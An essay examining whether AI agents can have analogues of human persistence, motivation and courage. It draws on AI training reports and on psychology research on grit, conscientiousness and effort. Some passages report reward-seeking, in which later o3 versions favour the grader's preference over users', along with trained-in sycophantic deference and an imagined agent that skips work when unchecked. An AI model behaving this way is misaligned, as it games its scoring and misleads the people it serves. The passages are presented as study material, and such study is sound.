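# Whether AI systems can have analogues of human persistence, motivation and courage

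## The argument about determination, courage and machine intelligence

People often credit human achievement to persistence, motivation and courage, alongside intelligence and luck. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly measure how well a system solves problems, writes software or answers questions, rather than whether it has these other traits. Whether an AI system could have persistence, motivation or courage, or something that serves the same function, matters for forecasts of how powerful such systems can become. If those traits determine how much people can achieve, a very intelligent machine without them might achieve little. The question involves psychology, the philosophy of mind and the engineering of AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to complete tasks over many steps.

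### The objection

*Human level is not the limit*, an introductory article on AI risk from AISafety.info, reports that some people argue AI cannot become very powerful because the limiting factor in human success is something other than intelligence, "perhaps determination or courage". A limiting factor is the input whose shortage holds back the result, so adding more of the other inputs helps little, just as a bakery with one oven and plenty of flour can't bake more bread by buying more flour.

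The argument's starting point is popular well outside the debate about AI. Osmani (2025), in *High Agency Matters*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that agency, roughly the capacity to take initiative, is more powerful and scarcer than intelligence. *Intelligence as privilege escalation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats it as uncontroversial that the most politically powerful people are not the smartest. These claims count against powerful AI only if AI systems would be short of the missing trait, since a lack of determination could limit every human career while machines had plenty of it.

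The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a version of that further claim in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words. He said his roommate was the smartest person he had ever met, but spent his days lying around playing World of Warcraft, and that an AI might likewise do very little with its abilities. He also suggested that greater intelligence might itself reduce motivation, because despair might cripple a mind much smarter than ours, or contemplation might fill its time. The roommate shows only that high intelligence and low motivation can occur together. If raising intelligence lowered motivation, that would undermine forecasts of powerful AI far more, but Cegłowski offered this only as a possibility and gave no evidence for it.

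The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, answered the talk point by point. On the roommate, MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) gives two reasons to expect ambitious systems. The first is commercial. Companies profit from systems that solve more problems faster and more reliably, not from one that plays World of Warcraft perfectly and does nothing else. The second is mathematical. Game theory, economics and AI all describe agents that maximise some quantity, and maximisation is easier to specify than laziness. The commercial reason has aged better, because developers now train their models rather than writing down a formula for the finished system to maximise, and a model's tendencies depend on what the training produces.

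### The reply in three premises

AISafety.info answers the objection after listing advantages that AI systems could gain over human brains, among them size, speed and ease of copying. The last advantage on the list is dedication, meaning that an AI system could work around the clock without resting or losing motivation. But a machine can lack fatigue without having determination, as a pocket calculator does. In its separate answer to the objection, AISafety.info argues that even if the objectors are right about people, the same processes that will optimise the intelligence of future systems can also optimise their determination, their courage "and any other cognitive trait that matters". This reply disputes only the step from people to machines. It has three premises.

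1. The traits are cognitive. Determination, courage and whatever else limits human success are products of processes in the brain.
2. Training can reach them. The methods that improve an AI system's problem solving can also change how far it shows these traits, or conduct that does their work.
3. Whatever raises performance gets selected. If a trait helps a system to score better, training will favour versions of the system that have it.

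It follows that an AI system will gain each trait so far as the trait matters to its performance.

Few people doubt that determination happens in the brain, but it takes evidence to show that people who fall short lack something in the brain rather than money, health, status or other people's trust. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* describes power as an asset that its holder can only partly transfer. If soldiers follow a general because they have served under her for twenty years, a perfect copy of her courage would not make them follow whoever had it.

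To show that training can change a trait, researchers have to vary the training and measure the trait before and after, preferably on tasks that weren't used in training. To show that training selects for the trait, they have to link it to the score used in training, which may differ from performance in the world. A moderate amount of the trait may also score best. A reader of AISafety.info's article quoted it as saying "increase" and objected that opposite traits matter too; the article reads "optimize" at that point.

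AISafety.info claims only that the processes can optimise these traits, which does not show that they will. The reply rebuts a forecast that AI will stay weak only if developers have a reason to optimise the traits, and MIRI's point about profit provides one.

### What the word "intelligence" covers

Another reply rejects the contrast between intelligence and traits such as determination and courage. Psychologists often use the word "intelligence" narrowly. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, quotes two psychologists, Hambrick and Burgoyne, who call the ability to solve problems the "essence" of intelligence. Under this definition, determination is separate from intelligence, and it makes sense to ask whether a lack of intelligence or a lack of determination holds people back.

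Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, uses "intelligence" much more broadly. In *The Power of Intelligence* he complains that people hear the word and think of "booksmarts", like the chess grandmaster who cannot get a date, and then object that professional success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". His own model of intelligence is a whole human being, a member of the species that left footprints on the Moon. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines intelligence as what separates humans from mice, not what separates nerds from jocks. Artificial intelligence then means an artificial version of everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, including an orator's power to move a crowd.

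MIRI's reply to Cegłowski gives the argument behind the comparison with mice. Humans are better than mice at making submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, yet human brains did not evolve for any of these tasks and have no separate module for each. Some abilities must therefore be very general. This is a reason to expect broad competence to spread across tasks, and it makes a machine that is brilliant at chess but helpless at everything else less plausible.

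The definition fits determination and courage less neatly. Mice work for food, return to a task after failing at it, and feel something like fear. The ability to hold on to an abstract goal for twenty years may set people apart, but some of the machinery of motivation is older than the split between the human and mouse lineages. A strict reading would therefore leave out part of what the objectors have in mind. The brain also regulates breathing, so a process isn't intelligent just because it happens in the brain. Yudkowsky and Soares probably intend the looser reading, since the supplement uses the phrase "the whole package".

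On that looser reading, anyone who says "AI will be intelligent but not determined" is describing a system that falls short of AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, which settles the dispute about the word. The objector can still predict that developers will build the problem solving and fail to build the rest. Only evidence about training can test that prediction, and each trait needs its own evidence, since a method that produces persistence might not produce courage.

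### Three traits and three kinds of analogue

*Persistence* means continuing towards a goal after setbacks or over a long time, when stopping is possible. For example, a bookkeeper whose accounts are out by 412 dollars shows persistence if she goes through the ledger a fourth time after failing to find the error three times, when she could write off the difference instead. Someone locked in the office until the books balance would do the same, but would show much less persistence because they weren't free to stop.

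*Motivation* is whatever in an agent selects its goals and sets how much effort it gives them. It explains why the bookkeeper investigated the discrepancy instead of opening the post, and why she spends the afternoon on it instead of ten minutes. *Courage* means acting for a worthwhile end despite danger to oneself and, on most accounts, despite fear. The bookkeeper traces the missing money to her manager's expense claims and reports them to the owner, though she is frightened and knows the manager could have her dismissed.

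An AI agent shows a *behavioural analogue* of a trait if it behaves as a person with that trait would, whatever causes the behaviour. Suppose an agent keeps the same books. Its log shows that it starts a fourth reconciliation by another method after three have failed, keeps working on the discrepancy while other work waits, and reports the expense claims even though the manager has written that he will replace any software that makes trouble.

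A *functional analogue* is an internal state or process that plays the same role in an agent that the trait plays in a person. For persistence, something inside the agent would have to register the failures, judge whether another attempt is worth the effort and keep the search going. For motivation, something would have to rank the discrepancy above the other work and direct effort to it. Courage is more demanding, because the agent would have to register the manager's threat as a reason for silence and then act against that reason. If nothing in the agent registers the threat, the agent resembles the bookkeeper only in its behavior.

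A *felt analogue* is a functional analogue that is also consciously experienced, such as the tedium of the fourth check, the wish to find the error, or the fear before sending the report. No one can tell from log files whether any such experience exists.

The argument about how powerful AI can become depends mostly on how AI systems behave. If a system keeps working on a set of accounts until they balance, the result is the same whether or not it was bored. The internal causes of its behaviour still matter to a forecast, because they determine whether it will behave the same way in situations nobody has tested.

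### How developers make an AI agent

Beam, a recent model from the company Reflection, shows the usual stages. Reflection described the model in unusual detail in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a neural network with 501.3 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active at a time.

In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a passage of text. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. Reflection used 23.8 trillion tokens, of which about 35% came from English web pages, slightly more than that from computer code, and 24% from science and mathematics. Nothing at this stage rewards finishing a task. But web pages and code histories record people who work on a bug for days as well as people who give up after an hour, and a network that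 predicts such text well can produce either kind of text.

Further training on long documents then extended the amount of text Beam can take in at once to one million tokens. Next, in a short phase of *supervised fine-tuning*, the model imitated worked examples that Reflection had filtered for correctness. The examples taught it the conversation format, the syntax for calling tools and some habits of reasoning.

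*Reinforcement learning* is training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and a program or another model scores each one. In a software task, for example, the program runs tests that failed before the model changed the code and should pass afterwards. The training procedure then makes the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely. Over four weeks, Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts at nearly one million tasks. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took longer than an hour. Reflection looked for tasks on which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, because when all the attempts in a group score the same, none is above average.

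The scoring also penalized effort. Each attempt had an effort setting that fixed its budget, and an attempt that used up the budget ended with no credit for correctness. Between two correct solutions, the shorter one scored higher. MIRI's remark about laziness looks weaker as a result, since a length penalty is easy to add to a score. The finished model did better on a software benchmark as the requested effort rose. How long Beam works at a problem therefore depends partly on a setting that someone else chooses, whereas the bookkeeper decides for herself to give up her afternoon.

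A trained model still only produces text. The *harness* is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output as new text, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness ends the session. Reflection describes a tool that lets a model run any command in a computer's terminal as the dominant way to give a text-only model control of a machine. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's advice to think of an agent as something like an employee or an intern. The comparison fails for persistence. An agent may carry on after a failed attempt because a line in the harness tells it to continue whenever it stops, while an intern does so for reasons of her own, though the log can look much the same in both cases.

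### What training selects

The premise that training selects whatever raises performance has a precise form. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for language models and arrived at an equation that evolutionary biologists have used since 1970, the Price equation. Give every possible attempt a score *s*, equal to 1 if the attempt shows a trait and 0 if it does not. Let *T* be the average of *s* over the attempts that the model would make, and let *ω* be the factor by which one training step multiplies an attempt's probability. For a trait that one can read off the output, the change in *T* is

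ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. Suppose that half of a model's attempts continue past the first failure, and that a training step makes those attempts 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the share of persistent attempts rises from 50% to 60%. If no attempt continues past the first failure, *s* is zero everywhere and so is the covariance. However useful persistence would have been, the step does not raise it.

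Training can strengthen a trait that the score does not measure. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which a user suggested an answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. It did not do so when they were right 10% or 25% of the time. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no more informative than a random guess. Deference had increased because it was correlated with reward. This supports AISafety.info's argument, since persistence could increase in the same way without anyone intending it. However, the model had only half a billion parameters, and the equation accounts for changes that have already happened but does not predict which traits will be correlated with reward in a large training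 run.

Rare behavior is harder to train. Reflection's procedure samples each token from the most likely options, which together make up 99% of the probability, so the score doesn't directly affect options outside that set. The model has to learn those another way, such as from worked examples or through spillover from related tasks. Beam showed such spillover when its score on a web-browsing benchmark rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a stretch of training that contained no search or browsing tasks. In a separate strand of Beam's training, on helpfulness and safety, some tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information, and it began to ask needless questions in ordinary conversation too. The questions became less frequent after Reflection added penalties.

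On this account, persistence is the easier case, because long software tasks involve many failed attempts and continuing often leads to success. Courage would require tasks in which the agent faces a threat and a grader rewards it for acting anyway. Reflection's list of agentic training domains, which ranges from mathematics and coding to web search and office work, includes nothing that obviously fits.

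Even when training does favour a trait, a model may show it only as a way to raise the grader's score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) calls such reward-seeking a natural attractor, because it raises the score under almost any scoring rule. The study took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run and taught each that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even when reasoning about the grader is rare at the start. A reward-seeking agent might search the ledger a fourth time whenever it expected a grader to check the total, and write off the 412 dollars when it did not.

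## Evidence on how far determination limits human achievement

The objection that AI will stay weak starts from the claim that a lack of determination or courage limits people more than a lack of intelligence does. Most of the evidence on this claim concerns persistence and related traits, such as conscientiousness, and hardly any concerns courage. How far the evidence supports the objection depends on which of two models "limiting factor" refers to.

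### Two models of a limiting factor

In a *minimum model*, only the scarcest input counts, like the single oven in a bakery with plenty of flour. If each *f* stands for the output that one input would allow, then

output = min(f₁, f₂, …, fₙ).

In a *product model* the inputs multiply:

output = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ.

A salesman who makes 40 calls a day and closes 5% of them makes two sales. He can double that by making 80 calls, which takes determination because people find effort taxing, or by closing 10% of his calls, which takes skill. In this model, neither factor alone limits his sales, although he sells nothing if either is zero.

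The objection depends on the minimum model, or something close to it. If determination limits what people achieve however intelligent they are, a machine with human determination and far more intelligence would have the same limit. But if the traits multiply, a machine with a hundred times a human's intelligence and half the determination would produce fifty times as much as the human. The objector would then have to argue that the machine's determination will be close to zero.

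### Shockley's eight hurdles

The physicist William Shockley modelled scientific productivity as the product of several factors. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he counted scientists' publications and found that some published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they run a mile or how fast they talk. The publication rates followed a log-normal distribution, in which most people publish little, a few publish a great deal, and the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve.

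Shockley suggested that a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. An ecologist's commentary, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, reproduces his list:

1. thinking of a good problem
2. working on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write up
5. writing adequately
6. profiting from criticism
7. having the determination to submit the paper to a journal
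8. persisting in making any changes the journal wants

If the researcher clears hurdle *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the publication rate is proportional to p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈. This would explain the log-normal shape, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve.

A researcher who is 50% better than average at all eight steps publishes about 25.6 times (1.5⁸) as much as the average researcher. If the same researcher is only average in the last two, determination and persistence, the figure falls to about 11.4 (1.5⁶). The table compares the two models when all eight factors start at 1.

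| Change | Output in the product model | Output in the minimum model |
|---|---|---|
| All eight factors rise by 50% | 25.6 | 1.5 |
| The first six rise by 50% | 11.4 | 1 |
| The first six rise by 50%, determination and persistence halve | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Only determination and persistence rise by 50% | 2.25 | 1 |

Intelligence has a large effect in the product column partly because Shockley gave determination only two of the eight entries. Calling the first six "intellectual" also overstates the role of intelligence, because working on a problem takes stamina and funding, and profiting from criticism depends partly on temperament. Without those two, a 50% improvement in each of the remaining four multiplies output by 1.5⁴, or about 5.1.

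Shockley's factors are probabilities, so none can exceed 1. If each factor is one half for a researcher, raising the first six to 1 would multiply her output by 2⁶, or 64. More intelligence could not improve those six probabilities any further, and three out of four papers would still fail for lack of determination or persistence. At that point the product model behaves like a minimum model, unless intelligence also increases the number of papers she starts or makes each one more valuable.

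According to the commentary, a single factor near zero makes the whole product small. One reader replied that a collaborator can make up for a weakness, so a scientist who never submits anything needs only a co-author who does. A harness that prompts an AI agent to continue could partly make up for a lack of persistence in the same way.

Shockley measured publications, not the eight abilities, so his data do not show that determination belongs on the list. Other processes also produce a log-normal distribution. For example, if early success brings funding and funding brings more success, a few scientists will publish far more than the rest even when all scientists are equally determined.

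### Galton and Cox on eminent people

Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who later coined the word "eugenics", argued that eminence takes capacity, zeal and the power to do a great deal of very laborious work, according to Pearson's summary in *Life of Francis Galton*. Galton rejected the idea that steady application alone separates one man from another. He wrote that a blacksmith's arm grows stronger with use, but that a man of Herculean build could manage some feats after a sedentary life that the blacksmith never could.

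Galton also thought that people with all three qualities would nearly always succeed. He described genius as a nature that will, "urged by an inherent stimulus, climb that path that leads to eminence". The claim is nearly circular, because he included zeal in what he meant by genius, much as Yudkowsky includes charisma in what he means by intelligence. Galton also chose his cases by reputation, so he had no comparable sample of able and zealous people who never became well known.

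In 1926 the psychologist Catharine Cox published a study of 301 eminent people based on biographical records. She estimated their IQs from what they had done as children and young adults, and collected ratings of character traits, including persistence, for a smaller group of them. She concluded that people with high but not the highest intelligence and the greatest persistence achieve greater eminence than people with the highest intelligence and somewhat less persistence.

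*Eminence, IQ, Physical and Mental Health, and Achievement Domain*, a reanalysis of 282 of Cox's subjects, found that the more eminent tended to have higher estimated IQs. Some of that link may come from the records, because biographers look harder for signs of precocity in the childhoods of very famous people. Hindsight could distort the persistence ratings in the same way, since success makes earlier stubbornness look like a virtue. Cox's sample also included only people who succeeded, so it can't show how many equally persistent people achieved nothing.

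### Grit

Researchers can avoid that problem by measuring the trait first and waiting to see who succeeds. Much modern work of this kind concerns *grit*, the psychologist Angela Duckworth's term for perseverance and passion for long-term goals, which she measures by questionnaire. Duckworth, Peterson and colleagues (2007), in *Grit*, found that grit explained an average of 4% of the variance in success, in samples that included more than 2,000 adults and 138 undergraduates at an Ivy League university.

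The share of variance explained, or R², is how much of the variation in people's results a predictor accounts for. With a single predictor, it equals the square of the correlation, so 4% corresponds to a correlation of 0.2. At that correlation, someone grittier than 84% of people would on average do better than about 58% of them.

*Much ado about grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) pooled 584 results from 88 samples with 66,807 people. Grit was only moderately correlated with performance and with staying on a course or in a job. It was very strongly correlated with conscientiousness, the tendency to be orderly, hard-working and reliable, which psychologists had been measuring for decades. Many items on the grit and conscientiousness questionnaires have almost identical wording. *Does grit protect against the adverse effects of depression on academic achievement?* gives the correlation between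 grit and academic performance as 0.18, and notes that admissions tests and class attendance both predicted it better.

The overlap with conscientiousness casts doubt on grit as a separate trait, but determination may still matter, and the much larger literature on conscientiousness is also evidence of how much. In pooled results from more than half a million people, conscientiousness correlated with performance at about 0.28 in education and 0.20 at work, in the same range as the correlations for grit.

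The perseverance half of the grit questionnaire has predicted achievement better than the half about keeping the same interests. Credé and his co-authors found that, after they controlled for conscientiousness, perseverance still explained some of the variance in academic performance but overall grit explained essentially none, as *Beyond standardized measures* recounts. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* describes two more recent studies that followed schoolchildren in Finland and China. In both, grit, and especially perseverance, predicted later achievement after the researchers controlled for earlier achievement and for conscientiousness or self-control. Perseverance is also the half closer to the kind of persistence that matters for AI systems.

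*Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* reports that, among German workers, grit was about a third as strongly linked to income and job prestige as cognitive ability was. Grit was more strongly linked than cognitive ability to job satisfaction and especially to working overtime. Grittier people tended to work longer, but grit was much less related to their pay.

### West Point and the effects of selection

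Determination has predicted achievement best in military training. *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success* (Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues, 2019) analysed a decade of data on 11,258 cadets entering the US Military Academy at West Point. Cognitive ability was the strongest predictor of academic and military grades, but grit and physical ability predicted who would complete the initial summer training and who would graduate four years later better than cognitive ability did.

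All these cadets had already passed a demanding selection. Duckworth and colleagues note that about 14,000 people apply each year for a class of about 1,200. If the academy admits only applicants who can handle the coursework, most cadets who leave will do so for reasons other than being unable to do the work.

Suppose that intelligence explains 23% of the variance in some outcome across the whole population, and that an institution admits people whose intelligence scores are only half as spread out as the population's. If the relationship between intelligence and the outcome stays the same, intelligence will explain about 7% of the variance among those admitted. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that intelligence hardly matters.

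Selection can also make two traits look opposed. In the West Point data, cadets with higher cognitive ability had less grit and were less fit. Admissions could help explain this pattern, though it also seems to fit Cegłowski's suggestion that greater intelligence might reduce motivation. According to RAND's *United States Service Academy Admissions*, the academy scores candidates on aptitude, athletics, extracurricular activities, faculty appraisal and school ranking. Applicants who are weak on every measure don't get in, so a cadet with modest test results has usually done well on something else. If two traits were unrelated among the applicants, and the academy took the top 1,200 of 14,000 on the sum of the two, the correlation among those admitted would be about −0.7. Actual admissions are much less mechanical, and many rejected applicants had higher overall scores than some who got in,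 so the distortion should be smaller, but it could still produce a negative correlation without any conflict between intelligence and grit.

Selection doesn't explain everything in the military studies. *Predicting ranger attrition* examined the selection course for the US Army's Ranger regiment, which had already screened its candidates for fitness. Fitness was still the strongest predictor of who dropped out, followed by personality and then cognitive ability. *The grit effect* followed soldiers through a 24-day special-forces course that required them to navigate alone with heavy loads. About half withdrew voluntarily. Grittier soldiers were more likely to finish, even after controlling for intelligence and fitness. Because people usually fail such a course by quitting, finishing it is nearly a direct measure of persistence. It is also a narrower achievement than designing a vaccine or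 running a company, so these results may not apply to achievements of that kind.

### Personality against intelligence

Economists and psychologists have compared the two kinds of trait more directly in surveys of the general population. *What grades and achievement tests measure* (Borghans, Golsteyn and colleagues, 2016) used four datasets and concluded that personality generally predicts important life outcomes better than IQ does. In a study of people born in Britain in one week of 1970, IQ at age ten explained only about 1% of the variance in adult wages, and personality measures explained more. Personality was also the better predictor in MIDUS, a survey of American adults. In a third study, which followed Americans aged 14 to 21 in 1979, IQ predicted wages better than personality did. The paper suggests this was probably because that study had only limited measures of personality.

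*The claim that personality is more important than intelligence...* (Zisman and Ganzach, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion. It reanalysed two of the same datasets and added four more, measuring personality by the "big five" traits (conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, openness and emotional stability). The table gives the share of variance each predictor explained without controls.

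| Survey | Education: intelligence | Education: personality | Pay: intelligence | Pay: personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US youth, from 1979 | 0.270 | 0.029 | 0.148 | 0.022 |
| US youth, from 1997 | 0.328 | 0.038 | 0.096 | 0.021 |
| US adolescents (Add Health) | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| US adults (MIDUS) | 0.305 | 0.061 | 0.091 | 0.049 |
| Wisconsin school leavers of 1957 | 0.199 | 0.079 | 0.058 | 0.079 |
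| German adults (PIAAC) | 0.168 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| Average | 0.232 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.040 |

Intelligence predicted education better than personality did in all six surveys. The results for pay were closer, and in the Wisconsin survey personality was the better predictor. That exception disappeared once Zisman and Ganzach controlled for sex, because the men in the sample were both better paid and more open to experience. For pay in the MIDUS survey, Borghans and colleagues had reported 0.018 for intelligence and 0.050 for personality. Zisman and Ganzach repeated the analysis with the same measures and obtained 0.091 and 0.049. They wrote to Borghans twice about the discrepancy, got no answer, and could not explain it.

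Golsteyn, Heckman and Humphries (2022) replied for the original team in a *Comment*. They called the finding that personality predicts success better than IQ a "side-result" and said their main point had been that achievement tests measure personality as well as intelligence, because motivated people learn more and conscientious people take tests more seriously. For the two youth surveys, Zisman and Ganzach had measured intelligence with the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which covers arithmetic, mathematics, vocabulary and reading. If scores on that test partly reflect personality, some of the success attributed to intelligence should be attributed to personality instead.

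The reply is strong on the two youth surveys but weaker on the Wisconsin survey, which used the Henmon-Nelson test. Borghans and colleagues had themselves accepted a version of that test as a measure of IQ, and intelligence still explained two and a half times as much of the variance in education as personality did in that survey. For the 1979 youth survey, Zisman and Ganzach also tried the IQ scores that Borghans's team preferred and got similar results, though only 12% of participants had those scores. So intelligence probably predicts education better than these personality questionnaires do, but the evidence on pay is less settled.

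The big five personality traits are also a poor proxy for determination. Conscientiousness comes closest, but its correlation with pay ranged from only 0.04 to 0.13 across Add Health, MIDUS and the two youth surveys, so on its own it explained less than 2% of the variance in pay. In the same surveys, the correlation between intelligence and conscientiousness ranged from −0.04 to 0.15. This gives little support to the idea that clever people are less driven, and suggests that selection explains much of the negative correlation between intelligence and grit at West Point.

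Some features of the comparison put personality at a disadvantage. The 1979 survey tested participants' intelligence at about age 20 but did not assess their personality until about age 53, long after most had left school. The personality questionnaire had ten items, two for each trait. Zisman and Ganzach corrected for the lower reliability of such questionnaires and found that most of intelligence's advantage remained. That correction deals with random error but not systematic bias. *Large Studies Reveal How Reference Bias Limits Policy Applications of Self-Report Measures* (Lira, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022) examines one such bias. People rate themselves against those around them, so a diligent pupil in a very diligent school may call herself lazy. Zisman and Ganzach concede that intelligence may have had the advantage only because tests measure it more accurately than questionnaires measure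 personality.

Effort also affects scores on intelligence tests. Borghans and colleagues cite an experiment in which less conscientious men did better on an IQ test when they were paid for good results, so their unpaid scores had understated their ability. An unpaid test therefore measures both ability and willingness to try, and a correlation between its scores and later success can't be attributed entirely to ability.

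Neither trait explains much of the variation in pay. Even if the average shares they explain did not overlap, the two traits together would account for only 12%. Measurement error accounts for some of the rest, and luck, money and authority probably account for a good deal more.

### What a correlation leaves open

Better measurements would make these comparisons fairer but would not settle the argument about AI, because a correlation depends on how much people differ in a trait as well as on how much the trait affects achievement. If every bakery in a town had the same oven, ovens would not explain why some bakeries made more loaves than others, even though no bakery could make a loaf without one.

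The product model shows the problem exactly. With two traits, intelligence *I* and determination *D*,

log(output) = log(I) + log(D).

If the traits are independent, the variance of the left side is the sum of the two variances on the right. Suppose the standard deviation across the population is 0.4 for log(*D*) and 0.2 for log(*I*). The variances are then 0.16 and 0.04, so determination explains 80% of the variance and intelligence explains 20%. Determination has the larger share because these people differ more in determination than in intelligence, even though doubling either trait would double anyone's output.

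A minimum model, in which achievement depends only on the scarcer trait, could produce the same split if that trait were determination for most people and intelligence for the rest. A machine with ordinary human determination and a hundred times human intelligence would produce a hundred times as much as a person under the product model, but only about as much as a determined person under the minimum model.

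To tell the models apart, researchers would have to check whether intelligence still helps people with little determination. In the product model, a 10% rise in intelligence increases output by 10% for everyone, but in the minimum model it does nothing for people whose determination is the scarcer trait. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from an overall R², because it averages over the whole sample. An experiment would be better still, since people who differ in grit also differ in health, family and schooling. Credé and his co-authors expect programmes that try to increase grit to have only weak effects on success. If they are right, the reason could be that grit matters little or that the programmes barely change it.

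Even a good experiment on people would cover only the human range of intelligence and determination. MIRI's comparison with mice shows how much the range matters. In a sample of mice and humans, intelligence would explain nearly all the variation in who builds submarines, however much determination explained among the humans alone. AI systems might also vary in persistence far more than people do. A model that ends its session at the first error message is less persistent than almost any employee, while a model in a harness that restarts it indefinitely may never stop. Among such systems, determination could explain most of the variation in results even if it explains very little among people.

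## Why people and AI systems give up, and how training changes it

People often abandon work that they could finish and would be glad to have finished. Psychologists and neuroscientists mostly explain this by the burden of mental effort, although they disagree about what makes effort burdensome. Developers choose much of what discourages an AI system from continuing, so they have a good deal of control over when it gives up.

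### Why mental effort is costly to people

Reading a word is automatic. Naming the colour of its ink takes effort if the two conflict, as when the word GREEN appears in red. Neuroscientists use the term *cognitive control* for whatever lets people pursue a goal against a habit or distraction of this kind. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, propose that the brain sets the amount of control by comparing the expected gain with the cost of the effort:

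EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

The *signal* is a choice of which task to do and how hard to work at it, and the *state* is the person's present situation. The total for each signal is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added together, minus a cost that rises with how hard the person works. The brain selects the signal with the highest total.

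Suppose finding the missing 412 dollars is worth 100 points to the bookkeeper. A careful fourth check has a 30% chance of finding the error and takes 20 points of effort, so its expected value is 10. Skimming the ledger has a 10% chance and takes 5 points of effort, for an expected value of 5, so she checks carefully. Two changes could make her stop checking carefully: more failures could cut her chance to 15%, or the same care could take 35 points of effort by evening. Either change alone would lower the expected value of another careful check to −5.

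Experiments support both parts of the formula. Shenhav and his co-authors cite evidence that people avoid tasks that demand control, and that within limits they will delay a goal or forgo a reward to do so. In *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* (2021), Frömer, Lin and colleagues found that people applied more control when good performance paid more, and when it had more influence on whether they got paid. In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (2013), Westbrook, Kester and Braver measured how much money people would give up to avoid effort. Someone who chooses 1.40 dollars for an easy task over 2 dollars for a hard one values avoiding the extra effort at 60 cents or more. This amount rose with the difficulty of the task, and it varied with people's age and with how readily they generally engage in demanding thought. Westbrook and colleagues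 warn that researchers can mistake differences in willingness to make an effort for differences in ability, a problem that also affects unpaid intelligence tests.

It is less clear why thinking should take effort. An older theory holds that self-control uses up a physical resource such as glucose. Kurzban and Myers (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, argue instead that thinking has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the next-best use of the same mental machinery. That machinery can serve only a few tasks at once, so a bookkeeper who uses it on the ledger can't use it on anything else. On this theory, the unpleasant feeling of effort is how people experience the calculation of this opportunity cost, and it leads them to put less effort into the task. *Feeling the force* explains that people can always daydream instead and enjoy it immediately.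 A hard task interferes with daydreaming more than an easy one, so its opportunity cost is higher. If the reward is fixed, a task also becomes less worthwhile the longer it lasts.

*An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* treats these theories as compatible. Besides energy and lost opportunities, it attributes stopping to the brain's limited processing capacity and the gradual weakening of the processing units that do the effortful work. *When do we experience effort?* rejects the idea that the feeling of effort is a signal of cost. People do not always avoid effort. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most participants preferred the easier of two tasks, but some chose the harder one at times, especially for a larger reward.

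The theories have different implications for machines. If the drawback of effort is that it uses up a limited supply of fuel, then fatigue comes from having a body, and a computer on mains power doesn't have it. But if the drawback is that the same capacity could be used for something else, it applies to anything with limited capacity and more than one thing to do, including a data centre.

### Fatigue, boredom, fear and rival desires

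A tired person works less well and also wants to stop. *How the Brain Decides When to Work and When to Rest* found that people adjust how long they work as they go, rather than planning it fully in advance. They keep a running signal of strain within bounds, and in the study's model the signal builds up faster when the task is harder. A language model has nothing like this by default. Its parameters usually stay fixed while it works, so the same network produces the first step and the thousandth.

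The text that a model has to keep track of grows as a session goes on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and that training on this ability helped. These lapses resemble those of a tired worker, but without the wish to stop. Each model has a *context window*, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. When the window fills up, the harness has to shorten the record or end the session.

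A token limit also ends a session abruptly. It stops the agent however promising the next attempt is, but it doesn't make the agent less inclined to continue. A penalty for long answers is closer to the way effort discourages people. Developers apply it during training, so it changes what the finished model tends to do, and the model may stop early even when the penalty no longer applies.

Boredom has no obvious counterpart in AI systems, because an agent with one task has no other activity, such as daydreaming, to turn to. The company that runs the agent does have other uses for its computers, and a length penalty is one way to make the model behave as though that mattered. But boredom is also useful to people. Shenhav and his co-authors list shrinking returns from a task among the signals that prompt people to switch to another. An agent that doesn't respond to shrinking returns might repeat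 a failed command hundreds of times.

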